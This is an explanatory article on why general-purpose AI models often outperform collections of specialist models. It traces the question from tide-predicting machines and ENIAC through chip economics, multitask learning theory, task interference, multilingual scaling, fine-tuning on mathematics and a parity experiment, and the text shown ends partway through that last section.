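# Why general-purpose AI models tend to beat collections of specialist models, and when mixtures of specialists do as well

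## From special-purpose machines to general-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model, or generalist, is a single model that performs many kinds of task, such as translating a letter, finding the fault in a computer program and explaining a clause in a lease. A specialist is a model trained or adapted for one task or domain, such as playing chess or reading chest X-rays. Until the late 2010s, nearly all useful AI systems were specialists. Since then, the best system for a growing number of narrow tasks has been a model that was not built specifically for them.

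Generalists tend to beat collections of specialists, meaning separate models that each cover their own tasks and share nothing when they run. But some systems that engineers assemble from specialist parts do as well as a single generalist, sometimes at lower cost. Any explanation of why generalists win has to account for these systems too.

Builders of calculating machines faced a similar choice long before large neural networks existed. They could build a separate machine for each job or a single machine for all of them, and the better option changed more than once as costs changed.

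### Machines for one kind of calculation

In the 1870s William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, designed a machine that did nothing but predict tides. The height of the water at a port is, to a good approximation, a sum of regular oscillations, each of which follows a cycle in the motions of the sun and moon:

$$h(t) = h_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i \cos(\omega_i t + \varphi_i)$$

Here $h_0$ is the average level, $\omega_i$ is the speed of cycle $i$, and $A_i$ and $\varphi_i$ are the size and timing of its effect at that port. Thomson's machine combined ten such cycles, according to the Science Museum Group's *William Thomson's Tide Predicting Machine, 1872*, and drew a year's tides for one harbour in about four hours. Each cycle had its own shaft, crank and pulley. In a later version, which Thomson described in an 1882 lecture, a cord fixed at one end ran over and under all the pulleys. Each pulley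 took in or let out cord as its crank moved it, so the free end moved by the sum of their effects. This version drew a year's curve in about 25 minutes.

The design was narrow, but it worked for every harbour in the world. The speeds $\omega_i$ come from astronomy and are the same everywhere, so the builders could fix them in the gears. Only the sizes and timings differ from port to port, and the operator set those on the cranks. A machine for a single harbour would have needed nearly all the same parts.

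The differential analyser, which Vannevar Bush created at MIT in 1931, could handle a much wider range of problems. It could approximately solve any differential equation up to the sixth order. Such equations relate a quantity to its own rates of change and appear throughout physics and engineering. The Computer History Museum's *Bush's Analog Solution* lists work on power networks, seismology and ballistics among the machine's uses. But operators had to reconnect its six mechanical integrators and several input and output tables for each new problem, which left them covered in oil. Time's *Three-Ton Brain* reports that another analyser, with ten integrators, took a long time to set up for a well-known equation about vacuum-tube oscillators. It then produced four solutions an hour, while the equation's originator had managed one every two days by hand.

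ENIAC, the large electronic computer that the US Army paid for during the Second World War, was so fast that it made the imbalance worse. The American Physical Society compares it with a differential analyser at the Moore School, the engineering school where ENIAC's designers worked. A result that took the analyser 15 minutes took ENIAC 30 seconds. But ENIAC was at first an assembly of units for adding, multiplying and so on, which its operators wired together differently for each problem. Working out the configuration, connecting the wires and setting the switches took many days, according to the Computer History Museum's *ENIAC*. Even if this took only three days, ENIAC saved fourteen and a half minutes per result, so it needed about 300 results from one configuration to recover the set-up time, ignoring the analyser's own set-up. The set-up was therefore worthwhile for artillery tables,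 which call for very large numbers of similar trajectories, but not for a one-off question in physics.

### One machine for every calculation

Turing had already given the theoretical answer in *On Computable Numbers* (1936), which defined a class of simple imaginary machines, each with a finite table of rules for writing symbols. A sequence of digits is computable if one of these machines can keep writing it forever without getting stuck. The paper's sixth section (*The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* reproduces its opening) claims that a single machine can compute every such sequence. Any machine's table of rules is a finite piece of text, so a machine that can read such a table as data and follow it can do whatever the original machine did.

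In the mid-1940s, engineers reached a practical form of the idea, which was to store coded instructions in memory and have the machine carry them out in sequence. A new problem then needed new instructions but no new wiring. Historians still dispute how the engineers got there. Shustek (2016), in *Programming the ENIAC*, credits John von Neumann with the first description, in a document of June 1945, but adds that nobody knows whose idea it was. Haigh, Priestley and Rope (2014), in *Engineering "The Miracle of the ENIAC"*, report that Nick Metropolis completed ENIAC's conversion to this method in April 1948, using plans by Adele Goldstine and others. The program that ran that month had 840 instructions and simulated neutrons during nuclear fission, a problem unrelated to artillery. However, coded instructions ran one after another, whereas the original wiring had let many units work at once.

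Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, concluded that because a digital computer with enough storage can imitate any machine that moves between distinct states, one computer can carry out many different processes, given a suitable program for each, and nobody needs to design a new machine for each one. He attached a condition, "considerations of speed apart", and the later history of hardware is largely about that condition. His theorem establishes which calculations a universal machine can do, but not how long they take or what they cost.

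The specialised machines once used to predict tides were accurate. Britain's National Tidal and Sea Level Facility reports that results from the Doodson-Légé machine, a late example, still compare very well with those of a modern computer. Norway's hydrographic service used a mechanical predictor until 1975. General-purpose computers replaced these machines because they could calculate the tides almost at once and do other work as well.

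### Why general-purpose chips won, and what brought special ones back

A chip built for one task can do it faster and with less power than a general-purpose processor, but for decades the economics favoured general-purpose processors. Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, describe the cycle behind this. Everybody bought the same kind of processor, the CPU used in ordinary computers, and the sales paid for research that led to faster designs, which attracted new buyers. Intel alone spent $183 billion on research and factories in a decade. By one estimate they cite, processor performance has improved about 400,000-fold since 1971.

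A special-purpose chip has fewer buyers over whom to spread its design cost, which Thompson and Spanuth put at about $80 million for leading-edge technology in 2018. Over a million chips that comes to $80 each. Over 15,000 chips it is more than $5,300 each. The chip also competes with a moving target. If it starts out $k$ times as fast as the current CPU, and CPUs improve by a fraction $r$ each year, the CPUs catch up after

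$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln(1+r)}$$

years. The table sets this simple sum beside the break-even volumes from Thompson and Spanuth's fuller model, which also takes prices into account. The 48% rate is that of the best years of Moore's Law (the long run of regular increases in the number of transistors on a chip), and the 8% rate is that of 2008 to 2013.

| Initial speed-up of the special chip | Yearly CPU improvement | Years until CPUs catch up | Chips needed to break even |
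|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 48% | about 12 | about 83,000 |
| 100 times | 8% | about 60 | about 15,000 |
| 2 times | 48% | under 2 | about 1,000,000 |
| 2 times | 8% | 9 | about 81,000 |

When general-purpose chips were getting 48% faster each year, a customer who wanted double the speed could wait for newer ones. Once progress slowed, waiting took too long, and special-purpose chips became worthwhile for many more uses.

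Special-purpose hardware did not become worthwhile for all uses. Thompson and Spanuth list four properties that make a calculation suit it: many steps can run in parallel, the work is stable and arrives at regular intervals, it needs few memory accesses per calculation, and it can be done at low numerical precision. Database work lacks these properties, so it gains little from special hardware, however large its market. Scientists with rare or fast-changing calculations have too little demand to cover the fixed cost. Many small users might have enough demand between them but cannot easily organise to pay for a design, though cloud companies can commission the hardware and rent it out.

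Training neural networks meets every condition. In 2017 the chip company NVIDIA estimated that a well-known image-recognition network ran at least 35 times as fast on a graphics processor (GPU) as on a CPU. Thompson and Spanuth count the GPU as a specialised processor because it runs at about a third of a CPU's clock speed but does roughly a hundred times as many calculations in parallel in each clock cycle. So today's general-purpose models run on fairly specialised chips. This works because a large network spends most of its computing time on the same arithmetic, multiplying big tables of numbers, whether the task is poetry or tax law.

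Some of the economics of special-purpose machines also applies to AI models. A specialist model's lead shrinks as generalists improve, and the best case for paying to build a specialist is a large, stable workload. The largest difference is in how different uses affect one another.

### Reuse and transfer

Running payroll programs on a computer does not make it better at predicting tides, because the programs are stored separately and do not alter each other. Turing noted in 1950 that a universal machine must be programmed afresh for each machine it imitates, and the earlier programs do not shorten that work.

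A neural network is different because its tasks use the same parameters, a large set of numbers that training adjusts little by little to improve the outputs. Training the network on one task can therefore change its performance on another.

Generality thus offers two separate benefits. The benefit of reuse is that one product serves many purposes, so its makers spread the cost of creating it over all of them. Transfer is the change in performance on one task that training on another task causes. For tasks $A$ and $B$, with $P_A$ as the score on task $A$,

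$$\text{transfer from } B \text{ to } A = P_A(\text{training on } A \text{ and } B) - P_A(\text{training on } A \text{ alone})$$

where the network's size and the training data for $A$ stay the same. A positive value is a gain. A negative value, called negative transfer, means that task $A$ would have done better by itself. One mechanism behind such losses is interference, in which tasks pull shared parameters in different directions.

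Computer users help each other indirectly. An office worker who bought a PC in 1995 helped pay for the faster chip on which a physicist later ran simulations. But that help came through the market, and a physicist with enough money could have had the faster chip without any office workers, so it counts as reuse. Transfer works through what the model learns, and extra spending on hardware does not replace it.

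The distinction between reuse and transfer affects what to expect from a collection of specialists. If general-purpose models offered only reuse, a collection could match a generalist on every task but would cost more. If transfer is positive, specialists that each train only on their own task's data will also perform worse, unless someone finds more data for each of them. If transfer is negative, the generalist costs less but performs worse. Real sets of tasks contain a mixture of these cases, which is one reason neither approach is always better.

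### From one model per task to one model for many

For most of the history of machine learning, developers built a separate model for each task. One team might collect labelled emails to train a spam detector, while another collected pairs of sentences to train a French translator, and neither model's parameters were useful for the other task.

In the late 2010s, language researchers widely adopted a two-stage training method. The first stage, pretraining, is a long run on broad data, typically a huge quantity of text, in which the model learns to predict missing or upcoming tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. The second stage, fine-tuning, is a shorter run on chosen data. Google's BERT, from 2018, is the best-known early case. Developers fine-tuned a separate copy of the pretrained network for each task, such as judging the tone of a review or picking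 out the answer to a question in a passage. The copies shared the same pretraining, but each became a different model, and in use they formed a collection of specialists.

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, did not need a separate copy for each task. OpenAI pretrained its 175 billion parameters on a single objective, predicting the next token of text gathered mostly from the web. That text contains translations, sums, arguments, recipes and program code, so a model that predicts it well has to handle all of them. Users chose a task by writing an instruction or a few worked examples in the prompt, the text the model receives as input, and the parameters stayed the same. GPT-3 often scored below models fine-tuned for a particular test, sometimes far below. Its successors, with more training and with fine-tuning on many kinds of instructions, closed most of those gaps and overtook many of the specialists.

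Replacing fine-tuned copies with prompts resembles ENIAC's conversion. Fine-tuning a network for each task is like rewiring the machine, while prompting it is like giving the machine a list of instructions to read from memory. But Turing's universal machine follows any valid table of rules exactly, whereas a language model responds to a prompt only as well as its training allows, and no wording will get it to do some tasks. Its generality is a matter of degree, so people have to measure it task by task.

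### Three ways to compare

To ask whether generalists beat specialists is to ask at least three questions, which can have different answers.

An equal-size comparison tests a generalist against a specialist with the same number of parameters, on the specialist's task. An equal-budget comparison tests one generalist against a collection of specialists with the same total budget. A best-available comparison tests the strongest existing generalist against the strongest existing specialist, regardless of budget.

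A hypothetical hospital has ten kinds of paperwork, one of which is assigning diagnosis codes to discharge letters. We assume that a model's cost depends only on its number of parameters. The scores below are invented.

| Comparison | Generalist | Specialist | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-size: 1 billion parameters each, on diagnosis codes | 86% | 90% | Specialist |
| Equal-budget: one model of 10 billion parameters against ten of 1 billion, average over all ten tasks | 91% | 89% | Generalist |
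| Best-available: the strongest model of each type, on diagnosis codes | 94% | 96% | Specialist |

In the equal-size case, the generalist has to fit ten tasks into the space that the specialist devotes to one, and it scores four points lower here as a result. With the collection's whole budget, it has ten times the space, and it needs to learn whatever the tasks have in common only once. The best-available specialist wins because, in this example, a company trained it on millions of private letters that no generalist has seen. A new generalist that scored 97% would reverse that result but not change the other two rows.

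Equal-size comparisons come closest to isolating transfer, provided both models see the same data for the task. Equal-budget comparisons are useful for deciding what to build, and best-available comparisons for deciding what to use. The claim that generalists are now the strongest systems for many narrow tasks rests on best-available comparisons. On its own, it does not prove that breadth makes them strong, because the leading generalists have also had far more money and computing power than almost any specialist.

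Even "equal budget" is ambiguous, because it can refer to building a model or to running it. In the hospital example, the collection and the generalist each store 10 billion parameters. But to process a discharge letter, the collection runs only its 1-billion-parameter specialist for diagnosis codes, while the generalist runs all 10 billion. The generalist is a dense model, which means it uses all its parameters on every input. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model avoids some of this computation. Some of its layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The parameters used to process a token are called active parameters, and they may be a small fraction of those the model stores. Despite the name, an expert need not specialize in a subject such as law or chemistry.

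### Broad training and broad use

A model can be general in its training, in its use, or in both, and most of the confusion comes from models that are general in only one. A public chatbot is general in both, while a chess program that was trained only on chess games and plays only chess is general in neither.

A system of ten narrowly trained models, with a router that sends each request to one of them, looks like a single generalist to its user. The system handles many tasks, but none of its models has benefited from the others' training. More often, a broadly trained model is adapted for a narrow use. An insurer might fine-tune a pretrained generalist to sort claims and use it for nothing else. Or it might use distillation, training a small model to reproduce a large general model's outputs when sorting claims. Both resulting models are specialists by the definition above, because the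 insurer adapted each one for a single task.

The benefits of transfer depend on how broadly a model is trained, while the savings from reuse depend on how broadly it is used. The insurer's model can therefore keep much of what it gained from broad training, even though the insurer gives up the savings of using one model for everything. The developer of the underlying pretrained model still gets those savings, because it can sell the model to many other firms. When a specialist that began as a copy of a generalist beats a generalist, both models are products of broad training. The result may be good evidence for specialising a model at the end, but it is no evidence for training one narrowly from the start.

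## What tasks gain and lose by sharing one network

A model trained narrowly from the start has to learn everything its task requires from that task's own examples, including much that other tasks also require. Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000) gives the example of a program that tells the letter A from all other handwritten characters. It must cope with letters that are tilted, stretched or off-centre, and so must the programs for B, C and the rest, so a step that corrects such distortions helps with every character. Baxter also reports earlier work with Bartlett, in which they trained a measure of the distance between characters on 400 Japanese characters and then used it, unchanged, to learn 2,600 new ones.

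### How much data sharing saves

Multitask learning theory, the mathematics of learning several tasks together, splits each task's predictor into two parts. A representation $h$, shared by all tasks, turns the raw input into a list of features. A separate function $f_j$ for each task $j$ then turns those features into an answer. In a neural network, $h$ corresponds roughly to all the layers but the last, and $f_j$ to the last. Each part has a complexity, written $C$, which measures how wide a range of functions the learner can choose from. For simple models, it is close to the number of adjustable parameters. The higher the complexity, the more examples the learner needs.

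Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, consider a learner that has $n$ examples of each of $T$ tasks. It learns $h$ from all of them together, then meets a new task with $m$ examples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that the excess error on the new task, meaning the error beyond that of the best possible predictor, is at most

$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{shared}} + T\,C_{\text{task}}}{nT}} + \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{task}}}{m}}$$

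Here $C_{\text{shared}}$ is the complexity of the representation, $C_{\text{task}}$ is that of one task's own function, and $\nu$ measures how diverse the training tasks are. The fraction that contains $C_{\text{shared}}$ is the part that depends on sharing, and it splits in two:

$$\frac{C_{\text{shared}}}{nT} + \frac{C_{\text{task}}}{n}$$

The network learns the shared representation from all $nT$ examples, so the error from learning it falls as the number of tasks $T$ grows. Adding tasks does not reduce the error from learning each task's own function, because only that task's $n$ examples help with it.

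Earlier results have the same structure. In Baxter's analysis, the number of examples each task needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $C_{\text{task}} + C_{\text{shared}}/T$, in the notation above. He also proves a lower bound of the same form for one class of networks, so for those networks the formula is not just an artefact of a loose proof. Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2016), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, bound the average excess error over the training tasks themselves. Their bound adds a term for the representation and a term for the separate functions, typically of order $1/\sqrt{nT}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$ respectively, and a small term for the chance of an unrepresentative sample.

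Suppose the shared part is complicated and each task's own part is simple, with $C_{\text{shared}} = 10{,}000$ and $C_{\text{task}} = 10$. Each task has 1,000 examples. The table gives the sum $C_{\text{shared}}/(nT) + C_{\text{task}}/n$ for different numbers of tasks. The last column gives the number of examples each task would need to bring the sum to 0.11.

| Tasks learned together | Sum with 1,000 examples per task | Examples per task for a sum of 0.11 |
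|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.01 | 91,000 |
| 10 | 1.01 | about 9,200 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | about 180 |
| No limit | 0.01 | about 90 |

The theory puts the sum under a square root and multiplies it by a constant, so the sum itself is not an error rate, and a value as large as 10 only means that the theory guarantees nothing. The ratios are still informative. A hundred separate specialists would need 9.1 million examples between them to get the guarantee that a hundred tasks reach together with 100,000.

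Going from one task to 100 removes almost 99% of the sum. Beyond 1,000 tasks, little more can be removed, because the sum cannot fall below the 0.01 that comes from each task's own part. A task with plenty of data also gains less from sharing. With ten million examples of its own, the task in the table would start at about 0.001 without sharing. A specialist with a very large private data set can therefore do well alone, which is how the best-available specialist won in the hospital example.

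This reduces the number of examples a model needs. Broad training can also help it learn hard skills by building on simpler ones, which is a separate mechanism.

### When the saving is real

All of this depends on the tasks being related, meaning that one representation serves them all. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that a perfect shared representation exists and that the learner's class of functions contains it. They also assume that every task draws its inputs from the same distribution, which is plausible for a set of questions about the same photographs but much less so for poetry and tax law. Maurer and colleagues instead compare the learner with the best that any single representation could achieve on the tasks, so their result doesn't require a perfect representation. It holds for unrelated tasks too, but the best single representation may then be poor, and coming close to it helps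 little.

The tasks must also be diverse. If no training task depends on a certain feature, nothing in the data distinguishes a representation that has the feature from one that lacks it, and a new task that needs the feature gets no help. In the bound, $\nu$ measures this diversity. With the figures above, 100 training tasks and 1,000 examples of a new task, if $\nu = 1$ the bound is $\sqrt{0.11} + \sqrt{0.01}$, or about 0.43. Learning the new task alone gives $\sqrt{10.01}$, about 3.2. But if the training tasks are near-copies of one another and $\nu$ is only 0.1, the bound rises to about 3.4, and sharing no longer has an advantage.

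Theorists disagree about whether extra examples of old tasks help with new ones. Maurer and colleagues model the tasks as random draws from a wider population. In their bound for a new task, the error from learning the shared representation shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of training tasks. It does not depend on $n$, the number of examples per task, because two tasks with a billion examples each are still only two draws from the population. Tripuraneni and colleagues argue that a closely related bound cannot explain why transfer succeeds in practice, where developers usually have few training tasks and many examples of each. They instead assume that the training tasks are diverse, which gives a bound that improves with every example. That matches practice better, but nobody can easily check the assumption for a large language model, since doing so would require knowing the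 ideal representation.

Comparing two upper bounds also doesn't prove that sharing wins, because a learner that works alone might do much better than its guarantee. For one simple problem, Maurer and colleagues therefore give a lower bound on the error of separate learning. Each task is to tell which side of a plane through the origin a point in $d$-dimensional space lies on, and all the planes depend on the same $K$ hidden directions. With $d$ = 1,000,000, $K = 2$ and 100,000 examples per task, any learner that treats all directions alike and works on one task by itself will misclassify at least about 30% of new points, compared with 50% for guessing. Shared learning with an unlimited number of tasks is guaranteed to misclassify at most about 11%. Their proof requires the number of tasks to be far above $K^2 d$, which is four million here. They also note that multitask learning is not worth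 the extra computation if the data themselves have only about $K$ dimensions.

The theory thus gives a sound reason to expect gains and a rough idea of where they will be largest, but no usable forecast for a real network. It also leaves out the main drawback of sharing, which is that tasks may need different things from the shared part. Each task in these models has its own function $f_j$, and the most favourable results assume that the shared part can serve all tasks without compromise.

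### A theorem in favour of generalists

More recently, Dalla Riva (2026) compares generalists and specialists directly in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*. He calls the situations that a text might be about world states. A model merges two world states if it makes the same predictions for both. A task ecology is the mix of contexts in which the model has to predict the next token. The model's excess loss is its loss beyond that of a predictor that knows the state exactly, which still faces some uncertainty. Dalla Riva proves that the excess loss can be zero only if the model merges no two states that call for different predictions in the training contexts.

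His "generalist advantage" theorem takes a mixture of several tasks in equal shares. If a generalist has zero excess loss on the mixture, it has zero excess on each task, so no specialist can beat it on the specialist's own ground. And if a specialist merges two states that some other task distinguishes, it has a positive excess on that other task, of at least

$$(\pi_1 + \pi_2)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{JS}\right]$$

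where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the frequencies of the two states and JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart their correct predictions are, averaged over the other task's contexts.

Suppose bacterial and viral infections each make up 5% of a clinic's cases. A model that only writes bills can merge them, because their bills read the same. In the treatment notes, though, the next word is always "antibiotics" for bacterial infections and "rest" for viral ones. A billing model that has merged the two can at best give each word a probability of one half. This adds one bit of loss whenever one of these infections comes up, or 0.1 bits averaged over all cases.

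The theorem is correct but weaker than its name suggests, because it shows that a generalist has an advantage over any single specialist but not over a well-run collection of them. On a specialist's own task, the generalist only ties with an optimal specialist. It does better only when the specialist has to work outside its field, which a collection is meant to prevent. If every specialist has zero excess on its own task and each request reliably goes to the right one, the collection also has zero excess.

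The theorem also assumes that a zero-excess generalist exists, which is close to assuming the answer. Such a model has to preserve every distinction that any of its tasks requires. Dalla Riva proves that if no model in a given class can do this, even the best of them has a positive excess on the mixture. A generalist from that class might still tie with a small specialist on some tasks, but the theorem no longer guarantees this. It also doesn't cover training, because it concerns the best predictions that a model's distinctions allow, and a real model may fail to learn those distinctions or use them well.

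### How tasks get in each other's way

The smallest example of interference has two tasks and one parameter. Let the loss on task 1 be $(x-1)^2$ and the loss on task 2 be $(x+1)^2$. Task 1 alone would set $x = 1$ and task 2 alone would set $x = -1$, and each would then lose nothing. If they share $x$, training minimises the total,

$$(x-1)^2 + (x+1)^2 = 2x^2 + 2$$

which is smallest at $x = 0$. Both tasks then lose 1. More data or longer training would not help, because $x = 0$ is already the best compromise.

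The compromise can be uneven. If task 1 supplies nine times as many examples as task 2, it has nine times the weight in the total, and the best shared value is $x = 0.8$. Task 1 then loses only 0.04, while task 2 loses 3.24. So although a task with little data has the most to gain from sharing, according to the theory above, it also has the most to lose if it conflicts with a task that has more data.

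Networks learn by gradient descent, which means that training repeatedly nudges the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The gradient $g$ of a task's loss is the list of its slopes with respect to every parameter, and a training step moves the parameters a small distance $\eta$ times $-g$. A step for task 1 therefore changes the loss on task 2 by approximately

$$-\eta \, (g_1 \cdot g_2)$$

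Two gradients conflict when the product $g_1 \cdot g_2$ is negative, because a small step that helps one task harms the other. At $x = 0.5$ in the example, the slopes for tasks 1 and 2 are $-1$ and $3$. A gradient step on task 1 with $\eta = 0.1$ moves $x$ to 0.6 and raises the loss on task 2 from 2.25 to 2.56.

Tasks that conflict at the end of training may have helped each other at the start. If training begins at $x = 5$, both slopes are positive, so both tasks move $x$ down until it reaches 1. They conflict only between 1 and $-1$. An untrained language model is similar, because nearly all its tasks benefit when it first learns common words and basic grammar. Whether two tasks help or hurt each other can therefore depend on how far training has gone, as well as on the tasks.

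A second parameter removes the conflict, provided the model can distinguish the tasks. Let the output be $x + y$ on task 1, where the right answer is 1, and $x - y$ on task 2, where it is $-1$. With $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, both losses are zero. The gradients are now multiples of $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which are at right angles, so a small step for one task leaves the other's loss nearly unchanged wherever training starts. The original conflict came from a shortage of capacity, meaning room in the parameters to store what both tasks require. Adding parameters cannot resolve a conflict between tasks that have identical inputs but require different answers.

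This is the main reason to expect larger models to lose less from sharing. A larger network has more room to handle different inputs differently, so it can come closer to giving every task the parameters it needs. Gradients from different tasks may also conflict less in a larger network, because two random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. With one parameter, two gradients either agree or oppose each other completely, while with a million, random ones would be almost perpendicular. Real gradients are far from random, so this is only a tendency. Routing in an MoE model is meant to provide the same separation between inputs without running a larger network on every token.

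Dalla Riva gives a rule for which distinctions a model would give up first if it had to trade accuracy against simplicity. The model keeps two groups of states apart only if doing so improves its predictions by more than $\beta h$ on average. Here $\beta$ is the strength of the pressure towards simplicity, and $h$ is the extra information needed to record which group a case belongs to, which is one bit if the groups are equally common. Under this rule, breadth can reduce accuracy. Suppose a distinction between two equally common groups improves one task's predictions by 0.5 bits and is useless for all others. With $\beta = 0.02$, a specialist in that task keeps it. In a generalist with 100 equally common tasks, the average improvement is only 0.005 bits, so the generalist drops it. If the distinction improved all 100 tasks' predictions by 0.5 bits, the generalist would keep it too. On this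 account, a generalist under pressure towards simplicity would be strong on what its tasks have in common and weak on the details specific to each, like the hypothetical hospital's small generalist.

Dalla Riva does not claim that ordinary training follows this rule exactly, and one of his experiments suggests that a small share of the data can have a large effect. He trained a tiny language model on program code and tested whether it predicted properly nested brackets better than scrambled ones, using the difference in loss as the score. With all brackets removed from the training code, the score was about zero. It rose to 0.46 when bracketed code made up a tenth of the mix and 0.78 when all the code had brackets, so the first tenth produced more than half of the effect. Brackets are frequent and regular in code, though, and a rare medical distinction might need a much larger share.

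Making a model larger does not necessarily reduce interference between tasks, because developers usually train larger models on broader data too. Dalla Riva points out that a larger model can make finer distinctions, but broader data require more of them. Whether interference shrinks depends on whether the model's capacity to make distinctions grows faster than the number the data require.

### Adding languages to one model

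Translation and multilingual text are a good test because researchers can add tasks one language at a time. In 2020 Alexis Conneau and colleagues at Facebook AI trained models of a fixed size on between 7 and 100 languages. At first, extra languages helped those with little text of their own, but after a point performance fell for all languages, a loss they called the "curse of multilinguality". On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy dropped from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. Widening the network let a 30-language model catch up with the 7-language one, as one would expect if capacity was the problem. The 100-language model stayed behind even after a larger increase in width, partly because so many languages had to share one vocabulary of tokens.

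Those models were small by later standards, and the study did not establish how much larger a model must be for each added language. *ATLAS* (2025) estimates this by fitting scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and training data, to 774 training experiments on models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. It finds that a developer can double the number of languages without a loss in performance by making the model about 1.18 times as large and the total training data about 1.66 times as large.

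When the number of languages doubles, the model has to grow, so languages do compete for capacity. But the total data grow by less than a factor of two, so each language needs only about 83% of the text it had before, and text in the other languages makes up for the rest. Three doublings, for example from 10 languages to 80, would require a model about 1.6 times as large and about 4.6 times as much data in total, or about 57% of the original amount per language.

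With one model per language, doubling the number of languages doubles the stored parameters, the data and the training computation. The shared model's training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it grows by a factor of $1.18 \times 1.66$, or about 1.96, which is practically the same. But the shared model needs less additional text and storage. This matters a great deal for a language with few written sources, where no budget can buy more text, and very little for English. For someone who uses only one language, each request now takes more computation because the model is 18% larger than before.

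"Curse" is too strong a word for a trade-off of this size. The *ATLAS* figures are averages, however, and an individual language can do better or worse. They also apply only if the developer enlarges the model; at a fixed size, the loss that Conneau's team measured remains.

### Training on mathematics alone

Multilingual models learn their tasks at the same time, but developers also often fine-tune a broadly trained model on a single subject. Mathematics has been a popular choice because answers are easy to check and many people expect skill in mathematics to carry over to general reasoning.

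*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025, presented at ICML 2026) tests this expectation on more than 20 openly available models tuned for reasoning, all of them strong on recent mathematics tests. It also tests them on scientific questions, programming, planning as AI agents (systems that carry out a task in several steps) and following ordinary instructions. Most of the models failed to carry their gains in mathematics over to other domains.

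Finished models differ in their starting points, data and methods, so a survey of them cannot explain the failures. The researchers therefore ran a controlled comparison, training only on mathematics and varying the method. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce worked solutions, which often come from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, and training makes it more likely to produce those that score well, for instance by reaching the correct answer. The models trained with reinforcement learning transferred better to other tasks. Supervised fine-tuning on solutions from elsewhere often made the models worse at general tasks.

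*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* identifies on-policy training, in which a model learns from outputs it has just produced, as the key mechanism behind transfer to other domains. This holds whether the training signal is a reward or a supervised target. In the same study, off-policy fine-tuning, which uses outputs from another source, substantially changed the models' internal representations and choice of tokens, while on-policy reinforcement learning left their general structure in place.

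A plausible explanation is that on-policy training can only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally. A style of solution that the model writes once in a thousand attempts is rarely rewarded, so the parameters stay near their old values. Off-policy text can push the model hard towards words it would almost never have chosen, and this changes parameters that other tasks rely on. The one-parameter example shows the same effect. Two tasks trained together settled at $x = 0$, with a loss of 1 each. If training then continues on task 1 alone, $x$ moves to 1 and the loss on task 2 rises from 1 to 4, because training no longer includes the task 2 examples that kept $x$ at 0.

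These results are evidence against the idea that depth in one demanding subject makes a model better at everything. Multitask theory gives no reason to expect that it would, since mathematics alone is a narrow set of training tasks and its diversity $\nu$ with respect to, say, following instructions may be very low. The results are much weaker evidence against broad training. None of these experiments removes mathematics from a broad mixture to see whether the other subjects get worse, which would measure what mathematics contributes to a generalist.

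## How broad training makes hard skills learnable

Some skills are hard to learn from their own examples, no matter how many there are. The multitask bound assumes that a learner can find the best predictor its data allow. A real network has to find that predictor by gradient descent, and on some tasks almost no small step reduces the loss. If such a task is made up of simpler ones, also training on the simpler tasks can make it learnable.

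### A task with no partial credit

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, devised an artificial task with this property. It uses parity, which is 1 if a group of bits (zeros and ones) contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Each input has control bits followed by task bits. Each control bit stands for a simple subtask with its own few task bits. If only one control bit is on, the answer is the parity of its task bits, and if several are on, the answer is the parity of all their task bits together. The network has to learn from examples which task bits belong to which control bit.

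A tiny version has two control bits and six task bits. Subtask A uses the first and fourth task bits, subtask B uses the third and sixth, and the second and fifth never matter. Suppose the task bits are 1 0 1 1 0 0.

| Control bits | Task bits that count | Their values | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 (subtask A) | first, fourth | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 1 (subtask B) | third, sixth | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
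| 1 1 (composite) | first, third, fourth, sixth | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 1 |

Because the two groups do not overlap, the composite answer always follows from the simple ones:

$$p(A \cup B) = p(A) \oplus p(B)$$

Here $p$ is the parity of a group, and $\oplus$ gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they are equal. A network that can already do A and B has only this one easy step left to learn.

Without subtasks A and B, a learner gets no benefit from partial progress. Suppose a network has discovered that the first, third and fourth bits matter but has not yet found the sixth. The sixth bit is 1 in half of all inputs, and it reverses the answer each time, so the network is right only half the time, no better than chance. Finding three of the four bits has not reduced its loss. In subtask A, finding the right two bits gives perfect answers at once.

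The full experiment used four control bits and 64 task bits, with four task bits per subtask, so the composite of all four subtasks depended on 16 bits. There are 635,376 ways to choose 4 bits out of 64, and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. The difficulty of learning a parity grows exponentially with the number of bits, even though gradient descent does not try the choices one by one.

### With and without the simple subtasks

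Michaud and colleagues trained 40 small networks, which differed only in their random starting values, on equal parts of the four simple subtasks and the composite task. Within 2 billion samples, 27 of them learned the composite task. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it in that many samples.

More data cannot explain this difference. The networks that succeeded typically did so within 200 million samples, about 40 million of them composites. The networks that failed trained on about fifty times as many composites.

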